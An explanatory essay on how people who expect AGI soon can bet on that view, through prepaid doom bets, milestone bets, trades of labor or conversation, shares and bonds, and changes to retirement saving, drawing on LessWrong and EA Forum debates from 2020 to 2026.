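# How to bet money and life choices on short AI timelines

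## Kokotajlo's question and the replies it drew

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters call their estimates of when it will arrive "timelines". A person with short timelines believes that AGI, or AI of similar effect, will probably arrive within about ten years. That belief is relevant to decisions such as how much to save and when to change careers. Since many people expect AGI much later, someone who expects it soon ought to be able to profit by betting on it. But AGI might change what money is worth, or kill everyone who made the bet.

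In November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo asked the readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, how he could bet on short timelines. He joined OpenAI in early 2022 and later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. His best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025), written with Alexander and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI overtakes human ability during 2027.

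### Why winning would not help him

Kokotajlo gave something like a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. This is his term for the moment after which people can no longer much affect how AI turns out. He suspected that he took such early dates more seriously than most people, even in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing great harm. This was mainly because he thought early dates were more likely than others did, but also because he thought people have more influence over the outcome if AI comes soon.

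No odds would make an ordinary bet worthwhile for Kokotajlo. Suppose he wins W dollars if the point of no return comes before some date, which he gives probability p, and loses L dollars otherwise. Normally the bet would be worth pW − (1 − p)L to him, which is positive if W is big enough. But he wanted money to help make AI turn out well, and winnings that arrive after the point of no return can do almost nothing toward that. W therefore counts as roughly zero, however large it is, and the bet's value to him is about −(1 − p)L.

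The doubter could instead pay first, so that the money arrives in time to be useful. One commenter suggested a prepaid bet of this kind, in which the doubter would pay $100 immediately and get back $1,000 in 2035 if the world survived until then. Kokotajlo had already said in his post that he would do better to take out a low-interest loan. The commenter's terms work out at about 17% interest a year for fifteen years. On a $100 loan at 5%, with a single payment at the end, he would repay about $208. If he is right about AI, neither debt matters to him, and if he is wrong, the loan is far cheaper.

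Another commenter thought that Kokotajlo's real problem was leverage, which means investing more money than one owns. Lenders will lend a person little more than the value of his collateral because of counterparty risk, the risk that he won't repay. Companies with risky plans can instead sell shares to investors who accept the risk in return for part of the gains, but a person has no shares to sell. He can go to venture capitalists, who will want to know how his beliefs will make money, or to charitable funders, who will want a plan for making the world better. The commenter wrote that without either of these, he looks to outsiders like any other gambler.

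This is right about borrowing, and it limits Kokotajlo's claim, since a cheap loan beats a prepaid bet only up to the amount that someone will lend him cheaply. It does less to solve his actual problem. He had said that he did not need money to carry on his research, and that only a much larger sum would let him do significantly more good. He wanted help and knowledge, especially about what needed doing, and doubted that money could buy either. He had heard from several people that hiring does more harm than good unless the new person is both very capable and committed to the same goals. Such people existed, but most of them were working on other things, largely, he thought, because they expected AI later than he did. So he suggested a bet of effort instead of money, in which they would act for five years as if his timelines were correct, and he would act as if theirs were correct from then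 on.

### Three trades

The answers mildly disappointed Kokotajlo. On 28 November 2020, he posted his own proposals in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Each proposal is an offer to someone whose timelines are longer than his.

One proposal was for Kokotajlo to pay someone now in return for a promise that, if they later move a long way toward his view, they will say publicly that he was right and give him a platform. He would gain credibility while it was still useful, and the seller would get cash and risk little beyond embarrassment. Kokotajlo himself pointed out that the seller decides whether their view has changed, and the promise gives them a reason to decide that it has not. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure his own timelines were longer,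 said he would take the offer but would make the admission even without being paid. Kokotajlo conceded that the trade works best on people who would keep quiet without a bet but keep their word with one, "perhaps a narrow band of people".

He also offered to pay someone now for a recorded two-hour conversation about timelines and a coupon for two more hours later. He hoped to change the other person's mind sooner than events would, and he allowed that the conversation might change his own. The other person would give up four hours in return for the money and the same exchange of reasons. The risk is that neither person changes their mind. A variant was a public debate aimed at persuading the audience.

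Shah expected that nobody would change their mind. He would spend an hour on something with no impact for $1,000, so the deal would cost at most $4,000, or perhaps twice that during the next month or two, when he would be busy. In his experience, people behave much as before after such talks, even when they say they have changed their minds, and his own views shifted through reading, over a year or more. Kokotajlo replied that he had formed his current views mostly within the past six months. A year or two earlier he would have put his median 20 to 25 years away, so his views could evidently change. He said he might pay the $4,000, especially if he could count it toward his donations for the year, but Shah would not commit to giving the money away.

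Shah added that he would probably talk for free if Kokotajlo could not otherwise understand his position. Neel Nanda, who was skeptical of short timelines, offered a free call, and Kokotajlo accepted. Prices for a conversation ranged from zero to $4,000, and only Nanda's offer led to an agreement to talk.

The most ambitious trade was an exchange of labor. For five years, the other person would put x% of their work-hours into projects that Kokotajlo chose, within limits such as personal fit. After that, he would put x% of his own hours into projects of their choosing for the rest of his life. If x is 20 and he works for another thirty years, he receives one full-time year of work and owes six. Each side could expect to benefit, given its own beliefs, since he gets help while he thinks it matters and the other person gets six times as many hours. But he receives his share first, so the other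 person has to trust him for decades, and he still owes the hours if his forecast is wrong. Kokotajlo thought it was probably too much to ask of anyone except a person he already worked well with.

Shah turned it down for a different reason. He was very pessimistic about doing research he did not believe in. His 50% confidence interval was that he would have 10 to 100 times less impact, even if someone with his own timelines chose the project. He was also pessimistic about Kokotajlo working on Shah's topics. If the milder figure applies to both men in the example above, and their years are otherwise equal, Shah loses 0.9 of a year's value and gains 0.6, from six years at a tenth of their value. The trade is then bad for him even if Kokotajlo works all six years he owes. Kokotajlo agreed with Shah's criticism.

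Other readers were unsure exactly what he was betting on. One LessWrong reader complained that the trades depended heavily on trust, and asked which timeline he wanted to bet on and what longer timeline would leave someone indifferent to the wager. Without those figures, nobody could work out whether an offer was good. Kokotajlo posted a graph of his probabilities and said that both sides might have to judge by intuition. Intuition is a poor basis for promising away part of a working life, though it may be enough for buying a conversation.

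On the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael St. Jules suggested paying people who were undecided between causes to work on AI safety under short timelines, since they could hedge by donating some of the pay to other causes. He thought borrowing to fund this sounded "pretty crazy", however. Linch, also replying on the Forum, saw a bet on short timelines as one case of wanting money now more than other people do, and proposed borrowing from fellow effective altruists against future income if banks would not lend. Kokotajlo repeated that he wanted knowledge and help. He preferred to trade with people who already shared most of his worldview, because they were more likely to end up doing the work he thought most valuable.

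A LessWrong commenter proposed setting the stakes as shares of each person's net worth at settlement, for example 1% of one person's wealth against 2% of the other's. The stakes would then adjust automatically if AI made everyone vastly richer, or made land or energy matter more than dollars. The proposal works only if influence is still useful afterwards, and the commenter thought it pretty unlikely that wealth and influence would count for nothing. Kokotajlo did not think that condition held, because he cared relatively little about his own influence after AGI arrived and wanted above all to make its arrival go well. He offered to swap some of his later influence for some of the commenter's now. His claim that winnings lose their value therefore depends on his aims as much as on any prediction about the economy. Someone who wants to be rich after AGI arrives safely can give W a value well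 above zero, which makes an ordinary bet worth considering again.

### The Nvidia answer

One reply to the original question suggested that an investor could profit before any point of no return by betting on trends that are not yet obvious but that others will notice fairly soon. The commenter recalled the writer Gwern asking whether Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train AI, would become the most valuable company in the world if neural networks kept improving as they grew larger.

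The commenter was still doubtful. AI shares already looked overpriced by traditional measures, and the most promising laboratories were either private, like OpenAI, or parts of much bigger companies, like DeepMind. Nvidia was worth about $360 billion, so reaching first place would take roughly a sixfold rise, and the commenter found it hard to give that more than a 15% chance within a decade. Even at those odds, the bet could break even. A 15% chance of turning one dollar into six is worth 90 cents, so the other 85% of outcomes would need to return only about 12 cents on the dollar, on average. The objection depends more on how long the payoff takes. With even odds on a point of no return by 2030, money that arrives late in the decade has lost up to half its expected use to Kokotajlo.

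Nvidia took first place early, on 18 June 2024, according to DW's *Nvidia surpasses Microsoft as world's most valuable company* (2024). This was less than four years after the comment, and Nvidia's value of $3.335 trillion was more than nine times its 2020 value. The commenter had in effect assumed that the top company would stay the size it was in 2020, but the largest companies grew too. Nvidia's rise shows that investors can profit from a belief about AI well before the event that would make their winnings useless, though one success does not prove that 15% was a bad estimate.

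Holding on to Nvidia shares was harder. On 6 October 2026 the company's market value was at a record high, close to $6 trillion (Bloomberg, *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value*, 2026). Apple passed it on 30 October, when investors feared that heavy spending on AI would not pay off (The Straits Times, *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company*, 2026). By 12 November the shares had fallen 29% from early October. Thoelcke (2026), in *Nvidia Lost the World's Most Valuable Company Title*, cited rising interest rates, selling after the midterm elections and the resignation of the chief executive, Jensen Huang. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, put the company's value at roughly $3 trillion on Friday 20 November and about $4 trillion the next Monday, after the board reinstated him.

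At $4 trillion, a buyer from November 2020 still had about eleven times the original stake, while a buyer from early October 2026 had lost about a third. The second buyer might have been entirely right about AI. On 10 November, while the shares were falling, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. Buyers of other companies could have done worse. The Straits Times reported that Intel lost more than 45% in October and that CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, each lost more than 30%. Apple, which had largely stayed out of the spending, was the best performer of the seven big technology companies that year. Share prices also depend on interest rates, management and who ends up with the profits, so buying shares is an imprecise way to bet on when AI will arrive.

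### How his forecasts moved

Kokotajlo's dates and the event he is forecasting have both changed a good deal since 2020. The point of no return concerns human influence, and he thought there were several ways to reach it. He told St. Jules that even an AGI that was not an agent could lead there, for instance by speeding up research into agentic systems.

In February 2024, in a LessWrong comment under a post about retirement accounts, Kokotajlo forecast when AGI would arrive. Off the top of his head, he gave 15% each to 2024, 2025 and 2026, 10% to 2027, 5% each to 2028 and 2029, and a long tail after that. When a reader asked whether he really meant 15% for the current year, he said yes and added that, as an OpenAI employee, he could not discuss all his reasons.

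The AI Futures Project now uses narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, forecast two later stages in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

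| When | Event | Forecast | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2020 | Point of no return | About 50% by 2030 | LessWrong post |
| Early 2022 | AGI | Median 2029 | His later recollection on LessWrong |
| February 2024 | AGI | 45% by the end of 2026, 55% by the end of 2027 | LessWrong comment |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
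| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 | AI Futures Project |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |

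Kokotajlo's timelines have moved in both directions. Early in 2024 he put even odds on AGI within about three years. Around the start of 2026, his median for automated coding, a lesser achievement than AGI, was almost four years away. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before.

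The November change was much bigger. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI itself. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. It also reflects a change in his views as well as the passage of time, because his 2024 figures, updated for three years without AGI, would have given only about an 18% chance of AGI in 2027.

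Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the step from automating AI research to broader ability. METR's finding concerns the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often argue that broader ability will be held up by things METR did not measure, such as collecting data in other fields. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but has not settled on a view. If it is real, a person could win a bet on a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and lose one on Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

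## Bets with other people and in financial markets

### How a prepaid bet works

In a prepaid bet, the person who expects catastrophe receives a sum X immediately. If the world survives for T years, he repays R times X, adjusted for inflation. Suppose he gives doom within that time a probability p, and money earns a return of r a year after inflation. The repayment then costs him (1 − p)RX / (1 + r)^T in today's money. The bet benefits him if this is less than X, which means that

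p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / R.

A higher return lowers the threshold, since he can keep more money invested until he has to repay.

Bryan Caplan, an economist, made the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 and gets back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan saw this mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. Yudkowsky cautioned that the bet was not necessarily a firm forecast. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 and hoped to use Caplan's perfect betting record to keep the world in existence.

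Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a much larger bet in 2024. Grilo had once donated mostly to a fund that supports AI safety, but he had come to prefer animal welfare. He put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and thought it was about 90% likely to cause doom. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign Colbourn supports that aims to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organization he chooses, €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

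Grilo counted the term as 3.67 years. If money earns no return, Colbourn needs a probability of doom above 50% to come out ahead. If it earns 5% a year, which Grilo took as the historical real return on global shares, €1 grows to about €1.20 and the threshold falls to about 40%. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, so he expects to roughly break even with no return and to gain at 5%. He also thought $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 was worth much more than $19,000 at the end of 2027. If so, the bet makes sense for him even at a low probability of doom.

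Grilo's €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 in shares, so to break even he needs to receive about 60% of the €20,000 on average, after allowing for default and extinction. He expected to receive 90%, for a gain of €8,000, or about €6,000 after subtracting the lost investment return.

In 2026, Colbourn accepted Yudkowsky's terms with a larger stake and a much shorter wait (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). All three bets double the money, but the time allowed makes a big difference.

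| Bet | Paid now | Repaid if the world survives | Term | Implied real interest per year | Break-even chance of doom at r = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | About 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 years | 21% | About 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | At least 19% | About 40% |

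### Is it just an expensive loan?

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too. The same comparison led Kokotajlo to prefer borrowing. By that reasoning, the pessimist should take whichever debt has the lower interest rate, and 21% after inflation is a high rate.

One critic told Colbourn that no beliefs could make his terms rational, because he could instead borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him. He owned property, but his rental income was small and irregular, and he had failed to get a mortgage. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate could rise to 15% or more, and he risked losing the collateral.

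By these figures, the crypto loan still looks cheaper. Over 3.67 years he would owe about €14,200 at 10% interest and €16,700 at 15%, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. He might reasonably pay something to avoid a forced sale of his collateral, but he would need some further benefit to justify the bet's price. His experience with banks also partly answers Caplan's remark that he had never met an AI doomer borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, since some of them may be unable to borrow that much.

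Another objection is that the pessimist can't spend money he has to set aside for repayment. If Colbourn locked up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would do better to skip the bet and give €10,000 of his own to PauseAI. Yudkowsky raised this problem with Colbourn, though he had taken such a bet himself. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's bet, one defender argued that an extra $100 is still useful as a cushion, and that he could find the $200 repayment later by working more or spending less. This works if the pessimist can repay from future income or from assets he would otherwise keep. Colbourn had a rental house, start-up investments and cryptocurrency, and he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. The bet let him fund PauseAI without selling them.

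But if the pessimist sets nothing aside, the other person has little assurance of being repaid. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 and several people wanted to bet against him, but he struggled to find a way to guarantee repayment. As far as he knew, a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. An escrow agent or an automated crypto contract would tie up his money again, and the crypto contract would need far more collateral than the debt in case prices fell. In practice, then, these bets rely on reputation. One critic thought that a person who expected the world to end would have every reason to spend the money and worry about his reputation later. Colbourn answered that he put the chance of doom at about 60%, and that willingness to sacrifice the common good for short-term gain had created the danger in the first place. Grilo found Colbourn's altruistic motive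 reassuring.

Colbourn said he bet mainly to show publicly how serious he was. He thought a small bet would have less effect, and would rather have bet against someone hostile to worries about AI than against a fellow effective altruist. Some readers objected that if people accept bad odds to promote a cause, bets are weaker evidence of what they believe. Colbourn denied that the odds were bad for him. Still, no one can infer his probability of doom from the bet's terms without knowing how much he valued the publicity.

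### Bets on milestones

A milestone bet avoids prepayment by settling on a measurable event that should come before AGI, while money is still useful. In April 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a post that gave more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones:

- more than 80% on every task in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects
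- a single training run using more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed
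- Tesla's self-driving system making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered even odds that no more than one of these milestones would happen by 1 January 2026. Tomás B. took this bet, with $500 staked on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took a version that ran to 2030, risking $1,500 to win $500, so to break even on average he needed at least a 75% chance that two or more milestones would happen.

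Several readers pointed out that someone could agree with the original post and still refuse these odds, since 30% is well below 50% or 75%. Barnett answered that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so anyone who expected AGI soon should consider them more likely. Another reader complained that Helm-Burger would lock up his money for almost eight years for a 33% return, less than he could expect from an index fund. Helm-Burger wasn't worried about the details, because he wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously.

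Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. Barnett conceded because he expected to lose, though he did not think he technically had yet. GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it passed 80% on all 57 tasks. One of the winners said he would spend the money on equipment for AI safety research. Barnett and Besiroglu both paid him in time for the money to be useful, as Kokotajlo had wanted.

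The bet was less successful at settling the disagreement about timelines. After an AI system did unexpectedly well on MATH in 2022, Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many required little more than plugging numbers into formulas. Until then, he had relied on other people's descriptions of their difficulty. In his retrospective, he noted that the computing milestone needed only the existing trend to continue for another three and a half years. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, still far from a short timeline. About three years after the offer, one reader noted that the benchmark and mathematics milestones had all been met. The Tesla target remained unmet, as did the dishwashing robot, the one milestone Barnett had expected to be right about even if he was wrong on the others.

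A bet on economic growth comes closer to what Barnett meant by transformation. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because growth is measured from the peak, a rebound from a recession isn't enough to win, and only humans count towards the population. The bet settles as soon as official figures show such a quarter. The stakes aren't held in escrow, so nobody's money is tied up, but the winners depend on the losers to pay.

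At four-to-one odds, MacAskill's side breaks even with a 20% chance of winning if a dollar is always worth the same to them. If a dollar is worth only a fraction v as much to them in a world of explosive growth, they need a chance above 1 / (1 + 4v) for the bet to be worthwhile. If v is one fifth, that is about 56%.

Valuing a dollar at one fifth is a steep discount for a bet that pays so early. If an extra dollar is worth less in proportion to how rich a person is, someone whose income has just risen 15% values it at about 87% of its earlier worth, which puts the break-even probability at only about 22%. To reach one fifth, he would have to be five times richer or have some other reason to think money had become less useful. MacAskill's discount depends on how much good donations could still do, because Moll would pay the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. If Moll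 also values a dollar in that world at one fifth, he loses less by paying out, and the bet favors him at any probability below 56%. The odds therefore don't show that either side puts the chance of explosive growth near 20%.

### Interest rates

Financial markets let a person bet without finding someone who will argue with him. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that short timelines should show up in long-term real interest rates. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be rich soon. When people save less and borrow more, interest rates rise. In simplified form,

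real rate = impatience + yearly risk of doom + γ × growth,

where γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of doom, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% gives 31%.

They also modelled uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. In that model, a 50% chance of it arriving by 2032 added 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year real interest rate, and a 50% chance by 2027 added 13. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either AI was further away or markets were wrong. Anyone who believed markets were wrong could borrow at low rates, or bet against long-term government bonds, which fall in price when rates rise. They estimated that a three-point rise would cut the value of a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds by about 60%.

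Rates have risen since then, but by much less than that. The monthly average for 30-year bonds rose from 1.40% in December 2022 to 2.73% in May 2026, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) put the 30-year rate at about 2.95% on 24 September. *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reported that the 10-year real rate was also 2.95% on 3 December. On the same rough arithmetic, a rise from 1.6% to 2.95% would have cut the long-term fund's value by about 27%, before the interest and inflation adjustments that someone betting against it would owe. That trade may have made money even if beliefs about AI didn't change. Chow and colleagues themselves thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were better explanations for the rise during 2022.

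A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that informed investors would make this trade. A machine that pays its owner $100 the day after transformative AI arrives illustrates the problem. If money is worthless by then, the final owner gains nothing, so nobody should buy the machine to keep it, and nobody should buy it earlier to resell it. Similarly, a trader who bets on rising rates can profit only if other people change their minds while money is still useful. Investors could instead spend more, but the critic thought tens of millions of people would have to do so before rates moved. On this view, interest rates mostly reflect what ordinary savers expect, so low rates are weak evidence against short timelines.

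This seems right about the evidence, but it does not rule out the trade. Bond prices change daily, and a trader can profit years before AGI if savers begin to expect it. The critic assumed for the sake of argument that money would become worthless, but considered this unrealistic. Chow and colleagues had acknowledged that their trade would fail if AI killed everyone before markets could react. Borrowing avoids this problem because it does not require anyone else to change their mind.

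A more basic dispute is whether AI would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper that models growth rising from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6% to more than 20%. If that model is right, someone who bets against bonds could lose money even if they are right about AGI, while a shareholder could do very well.

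There is some evidence that long-term bond yields fall in response to AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were statistically significant only around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected general AI sooner. Removing any one, two or three releases did not change the pattern.

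In the standard model, falling yields would mean that investors expected slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also considered other explanations. AI might shift wealth toward people who own shares, leaving the households that buy safe bonds expecting to be poorer. It might also enrich people who save a large part of their income, or improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They could not distinguish between these explanations with their data. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone can download. Bond prices do seem to respond to AI, but to predict which way they will move, a trader would need to know much more than when AGI will arrive.

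Shares are the more popular choice among investors with short timelines, according to one participant in the Forum debate who knew many of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made such bets with borrowed money through his hedge fund, Situational Awareness. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reported that the fund nearly collapsed in July, when banks demanded more collateral. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, but AI shares fell again in October.

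## Saving, spending and retirement accounts

A person with short timelines can also bet without a partner or a broker, by changing how much he saves. Spending or donating money he would have saved for old age leaves him better off if AI makes savings useless and worse off if it doesn't. He can change the amount every month. But AI could also make savings more valuable, so expecting AGI soon doesn't settle whether he should save less.

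### Five futures

| Future | What savings are worth |
| --- | --- |
| Extinction | Nothing, so money does good only if people spend it or give it away beforehand |
| Abundance for everyone | Very little, because a comfortable life costs almost nothing |
| Abundance mainly for owners of capital | Perhaps more than ever, because wages disappear and people live on what they own |
| Job loss before any abundance | A great deal, and soon, if the saver can get at the money |
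| Little change | About what they are worth in ordinary retirement planning |

Expecting either extinction or universal abundance is a reason to save less. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book with Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He still has a 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, from his time at Google, but has added nothing to it for about ten years (Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. Elon Musk expects AI and robots to give everyone whatever they want, and in January he advised people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "it won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He was advising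 others, and his advice is not evidence of how he saves himself. As the world's richest man, he would also do well if AI enriched only the owners of capital, but someone who had followed his advice would not.

Even in a rich world, money might buy some things sooner. One LessWrong reader imagined a treatment for aging that at first costs a few million dollars, so that some people die just before they can afford it. Gwern thought this required a very unlikely coincidence of dates and prices. The reader replied that the dangerous period could last ten years, or 20 to 30 at the current pace of medical research.

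### How much less to save

In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, Denkenberger (2025) proposed multiplying your normal retirement saving by the probability that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy beyond recognition, will not arrive before you retire. Under this rule, someone who would normally save 15% of his income and puts that probability at 50% should save 7.5%.

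A toy model, which is not Denkenberger's own, gives nearly the same answer. Someone has an income of 1, saves a share s and lives on the savings in retirement. Savings will matter with probability q, and b is the weight he gives retirement compared with the present. With logarithmic utility, doubling his spending halves the value of an extra dollar to him. He then chooses s to maximize

ln(1 − s) + bq ln(s),

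which gives s = bq / (1 + bq). Investment returns drop out, because a higher return makes each saved dollar grow more but also makes him richer in retirement, and the two effects cancel. If he would save 15% when q is 1, then b is about 0.18.

| Chance that savings will matter | Denkenberger's rule | Logarithmic utility | More cautious saver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 75% | 11.3% | 11.7% | 13.8% |
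| 50% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.3% |
| 20% | 3% | 3.4% | 9.4% |

For the more cautious saver, doubling his spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to one eighth. He fears a poor old age, so he still saves most of the usual amount even at a q of 50%. One LessWrong commenter argued that only someone extremely confident about AI should change his saving much, because people benefit from consumption smoothing, which means moving money from rich years to poor ones. That is roughly right for the cautious saver but wrong for the logarithmic one. Denkenberger's initial calculations also suggested that people might want to save somewhat more than his rule implies, though he noted that most effective altruists are young enough to adjust later.

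The bigger difficulty is deciding what q should include. The rule counts only futures in which transformative AI doesn't arrive, but savings would also matter if it arrived and enriched mainly the owners of capital. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving before he retires, and thinks savings would still matter in half of those cases. His q is then 75%, and he should save 11.7% instead of 8.1%. Denkenberger recognized that governments might not provide an adequate basic income, but expected that savings would then grow quickly and living costs would fall, so a small sum would buy a lot.

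He made an exception for people who expect to lose their jobs soon, and it can outweigh the rest of the rule. Someone who will earn for five more years and then live on savings for five, until cheap, abundant goods reach him, has to save half his income to keep his spending steady. If he sees only a 20% chance of losing his income this way, he should still save about 17% under the logarithmic model, with equal weight on both periods. Unemployment benefits or a lower-paid job would reduce that figure. Denkenberger suspected that being able to change jobs quickly would be worth even more than savings.

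Some people suggest saving less and spending the money on a bucket list. Denkenberger pointed out that if AI turns out well, most things on the list will become easier and cheaper, so he would rather donate while donations can still make a difference. His argument is weaker for someone who expects extinction and wants to enjoy the time they have left.

### Stopping and starting again

In a LessWrong discussion in February 2024, Gwern defended saving less as a reversible decision. Other readers had cited the physicist Richard Feynman's anecdote that researchers at RAND, an institute that advised the US military, stopped saving for retirement in the 1940s and 1950s because they expected nuclear war. Gwern observed that nobody had mentioned any of them ending up destitute. They had skills that employers wanted, and they could start saving again once they saw that the war hadn't come. They would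 also have been in time for one of the longest stock market booms in history.

He thought people worried about AI were in a similar position. The next five to ten years would show whether AI was as powerful as they feared, and those who were wrong about the danger could start investing just as AI was making the economy boom. Optimists who save heavily are moving money from years when they are poor to years when they expect to be rich.

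However, someone who puts off saving has to save more later to catch up. Suppose he plans to save 15% of a steady income from age 30 to 65 and earns 5% a year after inflation. If he saves nothing until 35, he has to save about 20% from then on to end up with the same amount. If he waits until 40, he has to save about 28%. Five years of extra spending or donations may be worth this, but he can catch up only if he still has a salary. The RAND researchers still had theirs, but AI may do the most damage to the kind of white-collar work that Gwern was relying on. Share prices may also rise before he starts saving again, as Nvidia's did long before anyone could know whether AGI would be safe.

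### Competing to own capital

The strongest argument for saving more concerns a world in which capital replaces wages. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled how households would behave if they all saw it coming. When transformative AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. Wages, which make up 64% of output in the model, then go to whoever controls the AI. A household with capital k, when the average is K, receives AI labor in proportion to

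(k / K)^λ.

If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labor. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more. At higher values, the richest households get nearly all of it.

With λ at 1, the one-year interest rate starts at 9.85% if households share the timelines of Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasts, and at 16.34% if they share Metaculus's. Without competition for AI labor, the rate is about 3% in both cases. Households at first save around 80% of output, whereas without competition they would run down their capital for the first five to twelve years. Interest rates and saving can both be high because capital brings a share of AI labor and bonds do not, so bonds have to pay more interest before anyone will hold them. Because households start out equal and save equally, none gains on the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since households would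 all be better off if they could agree to save less.

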